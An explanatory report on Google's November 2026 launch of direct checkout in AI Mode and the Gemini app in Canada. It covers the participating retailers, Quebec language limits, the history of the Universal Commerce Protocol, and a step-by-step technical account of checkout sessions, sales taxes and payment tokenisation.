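# Google's direct checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app in Canada

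## What did Google launch in Canada in November 2026?

Google began offering direct checkout in Canada on 4 November 2026. Direct checkout is Google's name for buying a product inside its AI services without going to the shop's website. The first sellers were the athletic clothing company lululemon, the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart, the department store chain Simons, and some merchants whose online shops run on Shopify's software. Buyers pay with Google Pay, and the retailer, not Google, is the seller.

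Google opened checkout in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, to US users earlier in 2026, according to *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026). The Canadian launch expanded that service, according to *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026), published the day after the launch.

Google announced the launch in a blog post, *A new way to shop*, by Sabrina Geremia, the vice president who runs Google Canada. Nearly all public information about the terms comes from that post. The fullest retelling is *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026), an article for a Canadian technology news site. *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (Toneguzzi, 2026) covered the launch for the retail trade. The details below about payment, retailers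 and future plans are therefore mostly Google's description of its own product, which is good evidence of what Google offered but much weaker evidence of how well it works. Quintet's article, for example, does not describe trying to buy anything.

### Where people can buy

AI Mode is the part of Google Search where users converse with an AI model instead of reading a list of links. They can type a long, untidy question, read an answer written for it, and ask a follow-up.

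Direct checkout works in both AI Mode and the Gemini app, Google's general AI assistant on the web and on phones. People use the app for many things besides shopping. Quintet notes that it gained the ability to edit documents and spreadsheets a week before the launch. A purchase in the app can therefore start in a conversation about something else, such as planning a trip or a birthday.

### The terms

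Buyers pay with Google Pay, which uses the cards and addresses stored in their Google Wallet. A buyer who has shopped with Google Pay before should have nothing to type. Someone with an empty Wallet has to enter a card and an address first, and loses much of the convenience on that first order.

The retailer remains the seller of record, also called the merchant of record, which is the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for delivery, returns and refunds. If a shopper buys a sweater from Simons entirely on Google's screens, the contract is still with Simons, so Simons is responsible if the wrong size arrives. In *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, Google promises more broadly than the Canadian launch required that the retailer "always remains the merchant of record", however the shopper chooses to buy.

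Quintet reports that each retailer can also adapt the arrangement to its own business. The arrangement relies on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that AI services, retailers and payment providers use to exchange product, checkout and order data.

Google describes the launch as a step into agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which an AI system carries out some of the steps for the buyer, with the buyer's permission. The term covers everything from software that gives advice while the person places the order to software that picks the product and pays for it unattended. Direct checkout in Canada is near the cautious end of that range. The headline on Quintet's article, "Google Gemini Can Now Buy Stuff for You in Canada", suggests more independence than the software has under the terms, because the buyer still has to choose the product and agree to pay for it.

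Google began releasing the feature gradually in Canada on 4 November, according to MinuteTech's *Google permet désormais d'acheter directement dans Gemini au Canada* (2026), a short report from a Quebec technology site. Anyone who looked for a Buy button that week and found none may not have received the feature yet. The report gives no end date for the rollout.

Google timed the launch for the holidays, about seven weeks before Christmas. Its announcement cited a survey, run with the pollster Angus Reid, in which 59 per cent of Canadian holiday shoppers said they planned to use an AI tool.

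### One purchase, from question to confirmation

Suppose a woman in Calgary needs a running jacket for the winter. She opens AI Mode and writes that she runs before dawn, feels the cold and wants to spend no more than $200. AI Mode gives some advice and suggests several jackets. She asks which of them have reflective strips, and it compares them and shortens the list. Google says Canadians were already using AI tools in this way, to find ideas and to compare features and prices.

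She chooses a lululemon jacket, picks a size and a colour, and presses the Buy button on the listing. Google Pay brings up the card and delivery address from her Google Wallet. She reviews the order, agrees to pay, and gets her confirmation without leaving Google. Lululemon receives the order, ships the jacket, and takes it back if it does not fit. Without direct checkout, she would have followed a link to lululemon's website, found the jacket again, added it to a cart and checked out there.

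A request for a winter skincare routine would follow the same steps, with products from Shoppers Drug Mart instead of the jacket. But a routine may well include three or four products, so the buyer would rely more on the AI model's choices than someone buying one jacket who knows roughly what a good one looks like.

The Buy button appears only under certain conditions. Google's help page on AI Mode, as quoted by Schwartz, restricts the feature to people who are signed in to a Google account and are at least 18. The retailer must also be eligible, and Google offers checkout only from "certain product listings". A Canadian can therefore see two similar jackets in one answer and find a Buy button for only one of them.

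Direct checkout works only with retailers that cooperate, unlike AI agents that try to use a shop's website without an agreement. Quintet notes that Meta's Muse AI was blocked from completing purchases on Amazon in September 2026, and suggests that Google could avoid that kind of friction by working with stores directly. This approach also limits the choice of stores. Of the three retailers Google named, two sell mainly clothing and the third is a pharmacy chain. The Shopify merchants could widen the choice considerably, but Google described them only as "select" merchants, and neither Quintet nor Toneguzzi names any.

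### Which Shoppers Drug Mart products the service covers

Shoppers Drug Mart sells cosmetics, vitamins, cold remedies, snacks and milk, and it fills prescriptions. The November coverage gives only the chain's name, so it is unclear which of these a person can buy through Google. The best available guide is the February announcement by the chain's owner, the grocery and pharmacy company Loblaw, that it planned to sell through Google.

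In that statement, Loblaw (2026) promised to make its "health, beauty and apparel assortments" available in AI Mode and the Gemini app. Food was not included. This caused some confusion because Loblaw had announced a week earlier that people could shop for groceries through OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Canadian Press covered both announcements and confused the two. Its correction to *Loblaw partners with Google to allow customers to shop through AI Mode* (2026) explains that the Google arrangement covers health and beauty products and apparel, and that the earlier mention of food was an error.

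Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Loblaw Companies connects with Google to give Canadians new way to shop* lists the range as beauty, apparel and general merchandise, and does not mention health. Loblaw's own wording deserves more weight, and Retail Insider's *Loblaw Expands AI Commerce With Google Gemini* (2026) matches it.

The range for Shoppers Drug Mart is therefore likely to be health and beauty products. Loblaw did not say what "health" covers. Its statement does not mention prescriptions, so the word should not be read as including them, and it is unclear whether it includes non-prescription medicines as well as products such as vitamins and toothpaste. Loblaw sells clothing chiefly under its Joe Fresh brand, but Google named only Shoppers Drug Mart in November. The clothing part of the February plan may have been ready on 4 November under another name, or it may still have been in preparation.

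### Quebec

Google presented the launch as Canada-wide and appears to have intended the service for Quebecers too. It published the announcement in both French and English, and one of the three named retailers, Simons, is a Quebec company. MinuteTech also carries a 20-second Google Canada video whose file name identifies it as the French version of a Simons advertisement.

Google's help page, however, suggests that checkout in AI Mode is available only in English. Schwartz compared the page's wording in early October with its wording on 1 December. The older version limited checkout to signed-in adults "in the US, in English". The newer one adds eligible merchants in India, Canada, Australia and the UK, and keeps "in English" at the end. The language condition probably applies to every country listed, since it was there before the other countries were added, although the sentence could be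 read as applying it only to the last one.

In early December, a person in Montreal can probably buy from an eligible retailer when using AI Mode in English, but not in French. The wording on Google's page covers only AI Mode, so it is unclear whether the same limit applies in the Gemini app. The wording is also hard to reconcile with a French-language advertising campaign, and Google may have been slow to update the page. French-speaking customers can only be sure by checking whether the Buy button appears.

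Shoppers Drug Mart trades as Pharmaprix in Quebec, and it is unclear whether Pharmaprix was part of the launch. Quintet and Toneguzzi, writing in English, both list Shoppers Drug Mart among the first retailers. MinuteTech, writing in French for Quebec readers, lists Simons, lululemon and some Shopify merchants, but does not mention the pharmacy chain under either name. Pharmaprix may not have been taking part, or the list may be incomplete. MinuteTech describes the retailers it names as "among" the first, and according to a note under the article, staff used AI to summarise official sources and then checked the result, a process that could easily have dropped a name. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that Pharmaprix was not included.

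### What was missing at launch

Regular customers are most likely to notice that, as of 4 November, they could not spend loyalty points through Google. According to Quintet, Google said it would work with retailers over the coming months on new functions such as applying rewards at checkout. This matters more at the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart than it might elsewhere, because many of its customers save up PC Optimum points, Loblaw's loyalty currency, to spend all at once. Neither Quintet nor MinuteTech says whether purchases made through Google earn points. Until Google or Loblaw clarifies this, customers who care about points have a good reason to keep using the retailer's own site.

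Direct checkout is open only to merchants that Google considers eligible, and the launch coverage does not give the criteria. Small Canadian shops therefore could not simply sign up for the 2026 holiday season. In 2027, Google plans to offer a simplified version of the UCP connection through Merchant Center, the account in which retailers manage the product data that Google shows across its services. This would let more retailers switch on direct checkout for their own listings.

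Canadians also received fewer features than Americans. On 15 October, three weeks before the Canadian launch, Google introduced a shopping cart in the United States that holds items from several retailers and tracks price drops (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*). The Canadian terms include no such cart, so someone buying a jacket from lululemon and a face cream from Shoppers Drug Mart should expect to check out twice. The AI Mode help page also describes linking apps to a Google account, but according to Schwartz this was available only in the United States and India. Google has separately promised instalment payments in Google Pay through the lenders Affirm and Klarna, but for Canada, Quintet mentions only saved cards.

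By early December, the visible change for Canada was small. Google's help page now listed Canada among the places where eligible merchants could offer checkout in AI Mode, but the page's opening sentence mentioned only retailers in the United States, Australia and India. Schwartz reported the update on 1 December as news about Australia and India, and named no new Canadian retailer or function.

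## How did Google come to take orders itself?

Google had taken orders on its own pages before, through a service called Buy on Google. It let Americans buy a retailer's product there with a saved card, and the retailer shipped it. Google stopped charging retailers a commission on these sales in 2020, but closed the service in 2023 and went back to sending shoppers to retailers' own checkouts. Weak demand and retailers' wish to deal with their own customers may both have contributed to the closure.

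Direct checkout divides the work in much the same way, with Google showing the payment screen and the retailer making the sale. Google launched it in Canada about a year and a half after its first plan for AI purchasing, and changed its method during that time.

### The "Buy for me" button

Google announced the first plan on 20 May 2025, the day it opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Google Search's AI Mode is set to become the shopping assistant* (2025). Under the plan described in Google's *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes on*, a shopper would tap "track price" on a product listing, choose a size and colour, and enter the most she would spend. If the price fell far enough, Google would notify her. She would confirm the details and tap "buy for me", and Google's software would go through the checkout on the retailer's website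 and pay with Google Pay.

This was a price alert that could also make the purchase. It suited someone who had already chosen a handbag and could wait for a sale, but it was much less useful to someone still asking AI Mode which one to buy.

In September 2025 Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for signed proof that a buyer authorised an AI agent to make a payment. More than 60 companies backed it, including PayPal and Mastercard, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026). AP2 did not yet give shoppers anything to use, but Google later built on it.

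Google launched "Buy for me" checkout in the United States on 13 November 2025. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, named the first retailers in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (2025): the furniture seller Wayfair, the pet supplies shop Chewy, the clothing and homeware brand Quince and some Shopify merchants. On the same day, Google added product listings, prices and comparison tables to the Gemini app in the United States. The purchasing feature started only in Search, including AI Mode, so Americans could choose a present in the Gemini app but had to pay for it elsewhere.

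Canadians appear never to have had "Buy for me" checkout and to have gone straight from following links to direct checkout. Google limits "Buy for me" to people with an address in the United States or Australia, according to the feature's help page. (Further down, the page still lists only the United States, so Australia was probably added later.)

A weakness of "Buy for me" checkout was that Google's software had to navigate retailers' websites, which were designed for people. Google's next step was to get retailers' computers to take orders directly from AI software.

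### Why Google wanted a shared standard

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced UCP on 11 January 2026 at the US National Retail Federation's conference. Google had developed it with Shopify, Wayfair, Etsy, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard, Best Buy and the Indian online retailer Flipkart, according to Google's *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*.

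Two Google executives, Handa and Gupta (2026), explained the reasoning on the same day in *Under the Hood*. Without a standard, they write, retailers have to build a separate connection for every service in which they want to sell. They call this an "N x N integration bottleneck". In *Explaining UCP*, Rijo (2026) gives the example of 50 AI services that each sell the products of 50 retailers. If every pair needs its own connection, somebody has to build and maintain 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them.

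With a shared standard, each retailer publishes one description of what its shop can do, in a format that any AI service can read, and each service builds one piece of software to read them. For 50 retailers and 50 services, that makes 100 pieces of work. The gap widens as more companies join, since a 51st retailer would need 50 new connections without the standard but only one description with it.

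The real saving is smaller than this, because few AI services would connect to every retailer, and because a company like Shopify can connect many small shops at once. The full saving would also require everyone to adopt the same standard, and UCP already had a competitor in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had published in September 2025.

In *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, Pichai (2026) acknowledged that listeners might wonder why Google was adding another protocol. He said the industry needed one that worked globally and handled the finer points of shopping, such as a luggage brand offering a new-member price during a conversation with an AI model. This answers the objection only partly, since the owners of an existing standard could presumably have added such features to it. But standards are still useful when there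 are two of them. If the 50 services split between two standards, each retailer would build two connections instead of one, and the total would rise from 100 to 150, still far below the 2,500 needed without a standard.

### The first American retailers

Programmers could use UCP on 11 January, but shoppers could not yet do anything new. Accounts of what happened next disagree. Rijo writes that Target and Walmart turned on checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app that same day. PPC Land (2026), the marketing news site Rijo founded, also counted the two chains among the first sellers in its May coverage of UCP.

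Google's own pages contradict this. On 11 January, Pichai told retailers that they would "soon" see a buy button, and Google used the same word in its announcement. On 11 February, Google's head of commerce reported that checkout was "rolling out now" for Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart "coming soon" (Srinivasan, 2026, *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*). Target and Walmart are two of the largest American retailers, so Google is unlikely to have described them as "coming soon" if they had already been selling for a month.

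Etsy and Wayfair therefore came first, by 11 February, and Target and Walmart followed. The confusion may have started with Target and Walmart's own publicity. PPC Land's timeline records that they *announced* their UCP connections on 11 January, which readers could easily mistake for a launch. Their actual starting dates are less clear, but they were taking part by mid-October at the latest, when Constantin listed both among the retailers in Google's new American shopping cart.

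Starting in February, American shoppers could buy something in the middle of a conversation at its current price, without setting an alert and waiting. They could also do this in the Gemini app.

Google then removed some early limits. On 5 May, it extended checkout from AI Mode to ordinary search results in the United States, according to PPC Land. At first, shoppers could buy only one product at a time. Later in May, Google announced the Universal Cart, which can hold several. Google planned to release the cart in the summer, but it arrived in October.

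### Who governs UCP

A committee called the Tech Council steers the standard. Its founding members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined on 24 April 2026, according to a press release from Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). Walmart helped to develop UCP but is not one of the ten members.

Several of the newcomers had reasons to stay away. Microsoft and Meta have AI assistants that compete with Google's, and Stripe co-wrote the rival standard. Amazon's arrival surprised people most, according to Rijo, because eight months earlier the company had blocked Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from reading its site with automated software. The newcomers' presence makes it more likely that a retailer can reuse the work it does for Google with another AI service. But joining does not commit any of these companies to using UCP, and Amazon's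 seat on the council does not mean that people can buy its products in AI Mode.

It is hard to tell how much control Google has given up. Rijo says the enlarged council fills ten of a possible sixteen seats, which seems to count one seat for each company. If some companies send several representatives, that count is a poor guide to Google's voting power. The licence is a firmer safeguard, because others could continue with their own version if Google took UCP in a direction they disliked. Google published UCP under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use and modify the text and code without paying.

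The council's authority also covers only the standard. Google decides which retailers get a Buy button in AI Mode and the Gemini app, just as any other company using UCP decides who can join its own service. A shop in Halifax could follow the UCP specification perfectly and still not get a Buy button from Google.

### Loblaw's early announcement

Loblaw was the first Canadian retailer to commit to Google's checkout, on 20 February 2026, nine days after Google reported that checkout was rolling out with Etsy and Wayfair. Retail Insider called Loblaw the first large retailer in Canada to enable direct purchasing through Google's AI services, but Canadians could not yet buy anything this way. Loblaw gave no starting date, and on 20 May PPC Land still described UCP checkout as operating only in the United States. Loblaw's customers probably had to wait until 4 November, when lululemon and Simons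 were also starting.

The announcement may have come so early partly because checkout was only half of the news. Loblaw was a large and growing customer of Google's as well as a future seller on its pages. It also said it would make more use of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, in its supply chain, stores and choice of merchandise. Karthik Narain, the Google executive who commented on the deal, works for the company's cloud computing division, which sells these services, and he spoke mostly about Loblaw's use of AI across the whole business.

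Loblaw also wanted a reputation for adopting technology early. Its chief executive, Per Bank, presented the deal as proof of a commitment to technology, and its chief digital officer, Lauren Steinberg, described the company as a pioneer in Canadian AI. The grocery service in ChatGPT, announced a week earlier, was part of the same campaign. The two announcements also illustrate the problem UCP is supposed to solve, since one retailer had committed to working with two AI services within about a week.

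### Australia first, then Canada

Google said on 20 May 2026, at its annual event for advertisers, that UCP checkout would "roll out across Canada and Australia in the coming months" and reach the United Kingdom later. It also promised to extend UCP beyond shops to hotel bookings and food delivery.

Google launched checkout in Australia only a month later, by 19 June, according to *The Iconic, Kogan test Google's agentic AI checkout* (Kelly, 2026). The first retailers to try it were the online department store Kogan, the fashion seller The Iconic, Adore Beauty, the hardware chain Bunnings and the pet shop chain Petbarn. Australians could buy one item at a time, in ordinary Search as well as in AI Mode and the Gemini app.

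Canadians waited five and a half months, which loosely fits Google's promise to launch in "the coming months". The order of the two launches is a little surprising, because Loblaw had signed up in February, Shopify is a Canadian company that helped write the standard, and Canada borders the United States, where Google already ran the service. The need for a French version does not seem to explain the delay, because checkout in AI Mode still appears to work only in English. Retailers may have needed longer to connect their systems, or Google may have preferred to launch just before the holidays.

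The Canadian launch looks narrower than the Australian one in some respects. Google named three retailers in Canada, compared with five in Australia, although it also included some Shopify merchants. Quintet mentions AI Mode and the Gemini app as the places to buy, but not ordinary search results. It is also unclear whether Canadians can put several products from one shop into a single order. If they can't, someone buying a cleanser, a moisturiser and a sunscreen from Shoppers Drug Mart might have to check out three times and perhaps pay for delivery three times.

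### Why most Canadian shops must wait until 2027

In 2026, Google made a second promise to Canadian retailers, which it did not keep, about the tool they use to connect to checkout. An earlier version of Google's help page *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* said that the tool would roll out gradually in the United States, Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and would let retailers set up and test their connection from their Merchant Center accounts.

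The tool appeared in early October, but only for some American retailers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that retailers in those two countries would now have to wait until 2027. Google confirmed the new date for Canada when it launched direct checkout there a month later. Toneguzzi and Osmundson both accurately reported it as a plan for the coming year, but their headlines and summaries did not mention that Google had originally suggested it would come sooner.

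Google's two promises are easy to confuse because they used the same phrase. Google promised that Canadians would be able to buy, and since November they can. It also suggested that Canadian retailers would get a standard way to join, but they do not have one yet. Lululemon, Simons and Shoppers Drug Mart must have connected another way, presumably by working with Google directly. That is realistic for a national chain with its own programmers, but not for an independent shoe shop, unless the shop uses Shopify and is covered by Shopify's arrangement with Google.

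Rijo's report gives no reason for the delay, but two details suggest one. First, Google had expanded the tool. Its older help page offered retailers a way to test native checkout, in which the shopper completes the order on Google's screens, and identity linking, which connects the shopper's account at the store. By October Google had added cart transfer, which sends a filled cart to the retailer's own site for payment. Second, Google was evidently still working on the instructions as the first retailers came in. It updated its technical guide to cart transfer on 5 October, one day before the first reports of the American rollout. It had already missed its summer target for the Universal Cart, which uses the same cart technology.

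Second, Australia was also delayed. Australians had been able to use checkout since June, so the obstacle can hardly have been Canadian law, the French language or a shortage of willing Canadian retailers. The evidence better fits the explanation that the product ran late everywhere and Google chose to finish it in its largest market first. This is an inference, and Google may have had commercial reasons it has not shared.

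Even in the United States, retailers who want to use the tool must first do the technical work, then fill in a form and wait for Google to select them. If Google keeps those rules when it brings the tool to Canada, shops there will be able to apply in 2027, but many may not start selling through it until later.

### Which countries had checkout by December

On 1 December 2026, Schwartz reported an expansion to Australia and India, but the conditions on Google's help page also cover eligible merchants in Canada and the United Kingdom.

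The page is also an unreliable guide to dates. In early October it still listed the feature as available only in the United States, more than three months after Google had launched checkout in Australia. The December change was therefore at least partly a late update to reflect earlier launches.

India is the most likely real addition. Gulf Times' *Google tests Flipkart AI shopping* (2026) reported that Google was testing purchases from Flipkart, which Walmart owns, in late September. Сизов (2026), in *Google тестує покупки на Flipkart через Gemini та AI Mode*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch, wrote that some users saw a Buy button on phones, electronics and accessories, and that Google planned to widen the test in October, before India's festive shopping season. The button opened Flipkart's own checkout inside Google's service, so Indian shoppers may see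 something rather different from the Google Pay screen that Canadians see.

It is unclear whether checkout has launched in the United Kingdom. Google had promised to bring it there after Canada and Australia, and the conditions mention the country, which suggests that a launch was close or had quietly begun. But Schwartz names no British retailer and leaves the country out of the headline. Until a British retailer is found with a Buy button, it is safer to count four countries: the United States, Australia, Canada and, with slightly less confidence, India.

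No European Union country is on the list, and Google has not said when one might be. Constantin argues that the omission is deliberate. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the EU's Digital Markets Act, including €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, including shopping results. A Buy button that keeps shoppers on Google's pages could lead to the same complaint.

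## What happens between pressing Buy and the order?

When a shopper presses Buy, Google's servers send the retailer's server three main requests, which create, update and complete a checkout session. The session is the record on the retailer's server of one purchase in progress, including its items, taxes, delivery and status. The shopper completes the order on Google's own screens, an arrangement called native checkout, and the retailer receives an order much like one from its own website.

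Google's developer guides and the UCP specification describe how each step should work, but the connections that lululemon, Simons and Shoppers Drug Mart built may differ in detail. The fullest guide, Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, follows the 8 April 2026 version of UCP. According to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*, a newer version released in August requires some retailers to change their software, but they can keep supporting older versions as well.

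### What the retailer sets up first

Before a retailer can sell this way, it publishes a machine-readable profile at the path /.well-known/ucp on its website. The profile gives the version of UCP the shop uses, the address for requests, the functions the shop supports and the ways it accepts payment. The sample profile in the specification lists checkout, delivery, discounts and the linking of customer accounts as supported functions.

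Google also has a profile listing the functions it supports. Google first picks one of the UCP versions the retailer supports. The retailer's server then compares the two lists of functions and keeps those that appear on both, a method Shopify calls "server-selects". If a shop accepts discount codes but the AI service has no way to send them, the purchase goes ahead without them. In Google's example, the two sides share only checkout and delivery. Shopify hosts a profile at each merchant's storefront, which helps explain how small Shopify merchants could take part at launch alongside national chains.

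The functions' names help prevent impersonation. Each name starts with a web domain written backwards, so "com.google.pay" belongs to whoever controls google.com. If a function's technical definition is on a domain that doesn't match its name, the AI service must ignore that function. According to UCP, this check establishes who controls the name, but not whether that party is trustworthy.

To get a Buy button, the retailer must also give Google access keys, which the retailer's server uses to recognise Google's requests, and pass a series of tests. Google's support team then reviews the connection before it goes live, according to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*. The retailer must also mark individual products as available for native checkout in the data it sends to Google. Google says on its merchant help page that only listings with this mark show the button.

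### Creating the session

Suppose Anna, who lives in Ottawa, finds a wool sweater for C$128.00 with free delivery and presses Buy. The shop and the order are invented, but the messages follow Google's guide.

Google's first request contains the sweater's product number, the quantity, the language of the conversation and a partial address (Ottawa, Ontario, Canada and the postal code). The shop does not yet receive Anna's name or street. The partial address is enough for the shop's server to estimate the tax and work out which delivery services it can offer.

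The shop's server creates a session and sends back its contents, including the price, tax, delivery options, total and links to the shop's terms and privacy policy. If the shop also offers express delivery for C$15.00, that option appears with its price, and Anna can choose it on Google's screen. The session's status is "incomplete" because the shop still needs a buyer and a full address.

All prices are sent as whole numbers of cents, so the sweater is 12800 and free delivery is 0. Ontario charges 13% harmonized sales tax (HST), which combines the federal and provincial taxes. The tax on 12800 is 1664, for a total of 14464, or C$144.64.

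The price in the session comes directly from the shop's server, while the listing price comes from product data the shop sent to Google earlier. The two should match, but if the shop raised its price that morning and the listing is out of date, Anna should see the current price on the payment screen before she agrees to anything.

UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the part of the specification that covers checkout, requires Google to show every main line of the bill in the order the retailer sent it, and forbids Google from replacing the retailer's total with its own. Google may check that the lines add up to the total. If they do not, the software must not complete the purchase on its own, and should either reject the checkout or send the buyer to the retailer's site to review it.

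One session can hold several items, so the system would let a Canadian buy several products from one shop in a single order. Google starts such a session when a shopper presses "Checkout on Google" in a cart. The remaining obstacle may be that Canadians don't have this cart.

### Changing the address, and the tax

Anna decides to send the sweater to her sister in Gatineau, Quebec. When she selects the new address, Google sends an update. An update replaces the whole session, so Google resends the sweater and the delivery choice along with the address. The shop's server must then recalculate the tax and the delivery options.

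Buyers in Quebec pay two sales taxes, the 5% federal goods and services tax (GST) and the 9.975% Quebec sales tax (QST). The QST on 12800 cents is 1276.8 cents, which the shop has to round to 1277 because UCP amounts are whole numbers.

| Line of the bill, in cents | Delivery to Ottawa | Delivery to Gatineau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sweater | 12800 | 12800 |
| Delivery | 0 | 0 |
| HST (13%) | 1664 | – |
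| GST (5%) | – | 640 |
| QST (9.975%) | – | 1277 |
| **Total** | **14464** | **14717** |

The change of address costs Anna C$2.53.

Google's guide has an example for this case, with the labels "TPS / GST (5%)" and "TVQ / QST (9.975%)" in both languages. The retailer sends one tax line, 1917 in the example, and lists the two taxes beneath it, which must add up to that amount. UCP requires the AI service to show main lines but only recommends showing the details beneath them. The specification also allows several main tax lines, so a retailer that wants to be certain buyers see both taxes can send GST and QST as separate main lines.

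Google seems to have added the Canadian tax example while it was preparing the launch. In June 2026, an earlier guide, Google's *Native checkout*, allowed a breakdown of fees but did not mention one for taxes. Its sample requests also lacked the language setting that appears in the October guide. UCP accepts Canadian French, so the English-only limit on checkout in AI Mode does not come from the standard.

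### Pressing "Pay with GPay"

Anna checks the order, chooses a card and presses the payment button. Google then sends two requests, one after the other.

The first is another update, which now contains Anna's name, email address and phone number, her sister's name and full address, and the delivery choice. The buyer and the recipient can be different people, as they are in Google's example. The shop recalculates again and, if nothing is missing, changes the status to "ready_for_complete".

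The shop first sees the street address at this point, so a shop that cannot deliver to a certain building or a post office box may discover the problem only after the shopper has tried to pay. The recalculation could also change the total, and Google does not explain in the guide whether the shopper would have to agree again.

Google waits for a successful answer before sending the second request, which completes the session. This request contains Anna's encrypted card details and information for detecting fraud. The shop's server passes the payment to its payment provider, waits for the result and creates the order. It then sends Google the status "completed", an order number and a link to the order on the shop's own website. Google shows a thank-you page. Under UCP, the shop must also email a confirmation, so Anna should have a record of the purchase that does not depend on Google.

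Under Google's June guide, retailers should answer half of all requests to create or update a session within one second. Completing an order may take longer because the retailer has to wait for the payment, so half should finish within six seconds and 95% within ten. The availability target is low, at 95% for each kind of request. Anna's purchase needed four requests, counting her change of address. If each one succeeded 95% of the time and failures were independent, all four would succeed only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Real shops should do much better than this, and Google may repeat a request that fails, but a retailer could meet the target and still lose a noticeable share of its orders.

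After the purchase, the shop's server sends messages to Google when the order's status changes, for example when the parcel leaves the warehouse, so Anna can follow the delivery through Google as well as on the shop's site. Retailers must show that these messages work before Google approves their native checkout. The checkout session can no longer change, so a cancellation or return applies to the order, and Anna has to arrange it with the shop.

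### When a purchase does not go straight through

The retailer's server sets the status of a session, and Google's software responds to it. UCP defines six statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Something is missing or wrong, and Google can fix it | Google sends an update |
| requires_escalation | The retailer needs the shopper's input or approval on its own site | The shopper follows a link to the retailer |
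| ready_for_complete | The retailer has everything it needs | The shopper pays and Google sends the final request |
| complete_in_progress | The retailer is processing the order | Google waits for the result |
| completed | The order exists | The session is closed |
| canceled | The session has expired or is no longer valid | The shopper has to start again |

Anna's session went from "incomplete" to "ready_for_complete" to "completed". Most problems would only have kept it at "incomplete" for longer. If her bank had declined the card, for example, the shop could have reported a payment failure that Google treats as fixable, and she could have chosen another card on the same screen.

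Sometimes the retailer needs something that Google's screen cannot provide. In the specification's two examples, the retailer may need the buyer to pick a delivery time, or may require an extra check on orders over $500. The retailer then sets the status to "requires_escalation" and must supply a link to its own checkout. Google has to fix any smaller problems first, such as a badly formatted phone number, and then send the shopper to that link. The retailer should keep the contents of the session so the shopper does not have to start over.

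Which of these two statuses applies depends on what Google's screen can do. UCP uses the choice of a delivery time as an example of a hand-off to the retailer, but Google's guide treats a missing delivery time as something Google can collect itself. Two shoppers buying similar things could therefore finish in different places, one on Google and the other on the retailer's site.

A safety notice can also cause a hand-off. UCP lets a retailer attach a notice, such as an allergy warning, to a product. The AI service must show the notice beside the item and must not let the shopper dismiss it. If the service cannot show the notice properly, it must send the shopper to the retailer's site. This could affect a chain like Shoppers Drug Mart if some of its health products need such warnings.

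If the product has sold out before the session begins, the retailer's server may return an error instead of starting one, perhaps with a link to the retailer's site. An abandoned session expires after six hours unless the retailer sets a different limit.

The riskiest time is while the retailer is processing the order, because a second attempt could charge the buyer twice. A July 2026 draft of UCP's *Checkout Capability* tightens the rules for this stage. Once the retailer has accepted the final request, Google must not start another update or completion, though it may keep checking the latest status. It may try to cancel only if there is no other way to continue, and it must not assume the cancellation worked until the retailer confirms it, because the order might go through at the same moment.

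UCP already has a way to handle member prices, too. An AI service can pass on a shopper's claim to belong to a loyalty programme, and the retailer can apply the member price provisionally but must verify the claim before completing the order. The Canadian launch therefore lacked rewards more because of what Google and the retailers had built than because of a gap in the standard.

### Where the card number goes

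Anna's card number passes through the shop's server in a form that the shop cannot read.

The shop's profile already lists the card networks it accepts and its payment provider, the company that processes its card payments. When Anna presses the payment button, Google Pay takes the card she has chosen from her Google Wallet and encrypts its details for that provider. Google sends the result, a long string of characters called a token, to the shop, which forwards it unchanged. Google (2026) states in its January specification for Google Pay under UCP that a business passing on such a token cannot decrypt it.

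The payment provider Checkout.com describes its part of the process in *Accept a payment via Google AI*, a guide for its retail customers. The shop exchanges Google's token for one from Checkout.com, then uses the new token to request a payment, specifying the amount and currency. Checkout.com replies with whether the payment succeeded. Encrypted card data passes through the shop's servers, though a thief couldn't use it without the key, so Checkout.com slightly overstates the case when it tells retailers that card data will not touch their servers.

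The three companies therefore receive different information. Google knows the product, the total, the delivery address, the card Anna used and the order's later status. The shop receives the order, the names and addresses, Anna's contact details, the brand of her card and its last four digits. The payment provider gets the full card number and the amount, and does not need to know that Anna is buying a sweater.

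The shop also loses some of the clues it normally uses to detect fraud, since Anna never visits its website. Google sends substitutes with the final request. In the October guide, these include an internet address, an identifier for the buyer and fields for the results of checks on the card's security code and billing address. The June guide had only an empty placeholder for them.

It is less clear how much the shop learns about the conversation that led to the purchase. UCP has an optional field for the buyer's purpose, with the example "looking for a gift under $50", but Google's sample requests omit it and include only the language. The specification recommends, but does not require, keeping such background information free of anything that identifies the buyer. The shop receives the buyer's name later in the same session anyway.

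Large retailers can choose to decrypt the card details themselves and deal directly with the card networks, but Google allows this only if they can document that they meet the highest level of the card industry's security standard. The division described above then changes, because the retailer sees the full card number.

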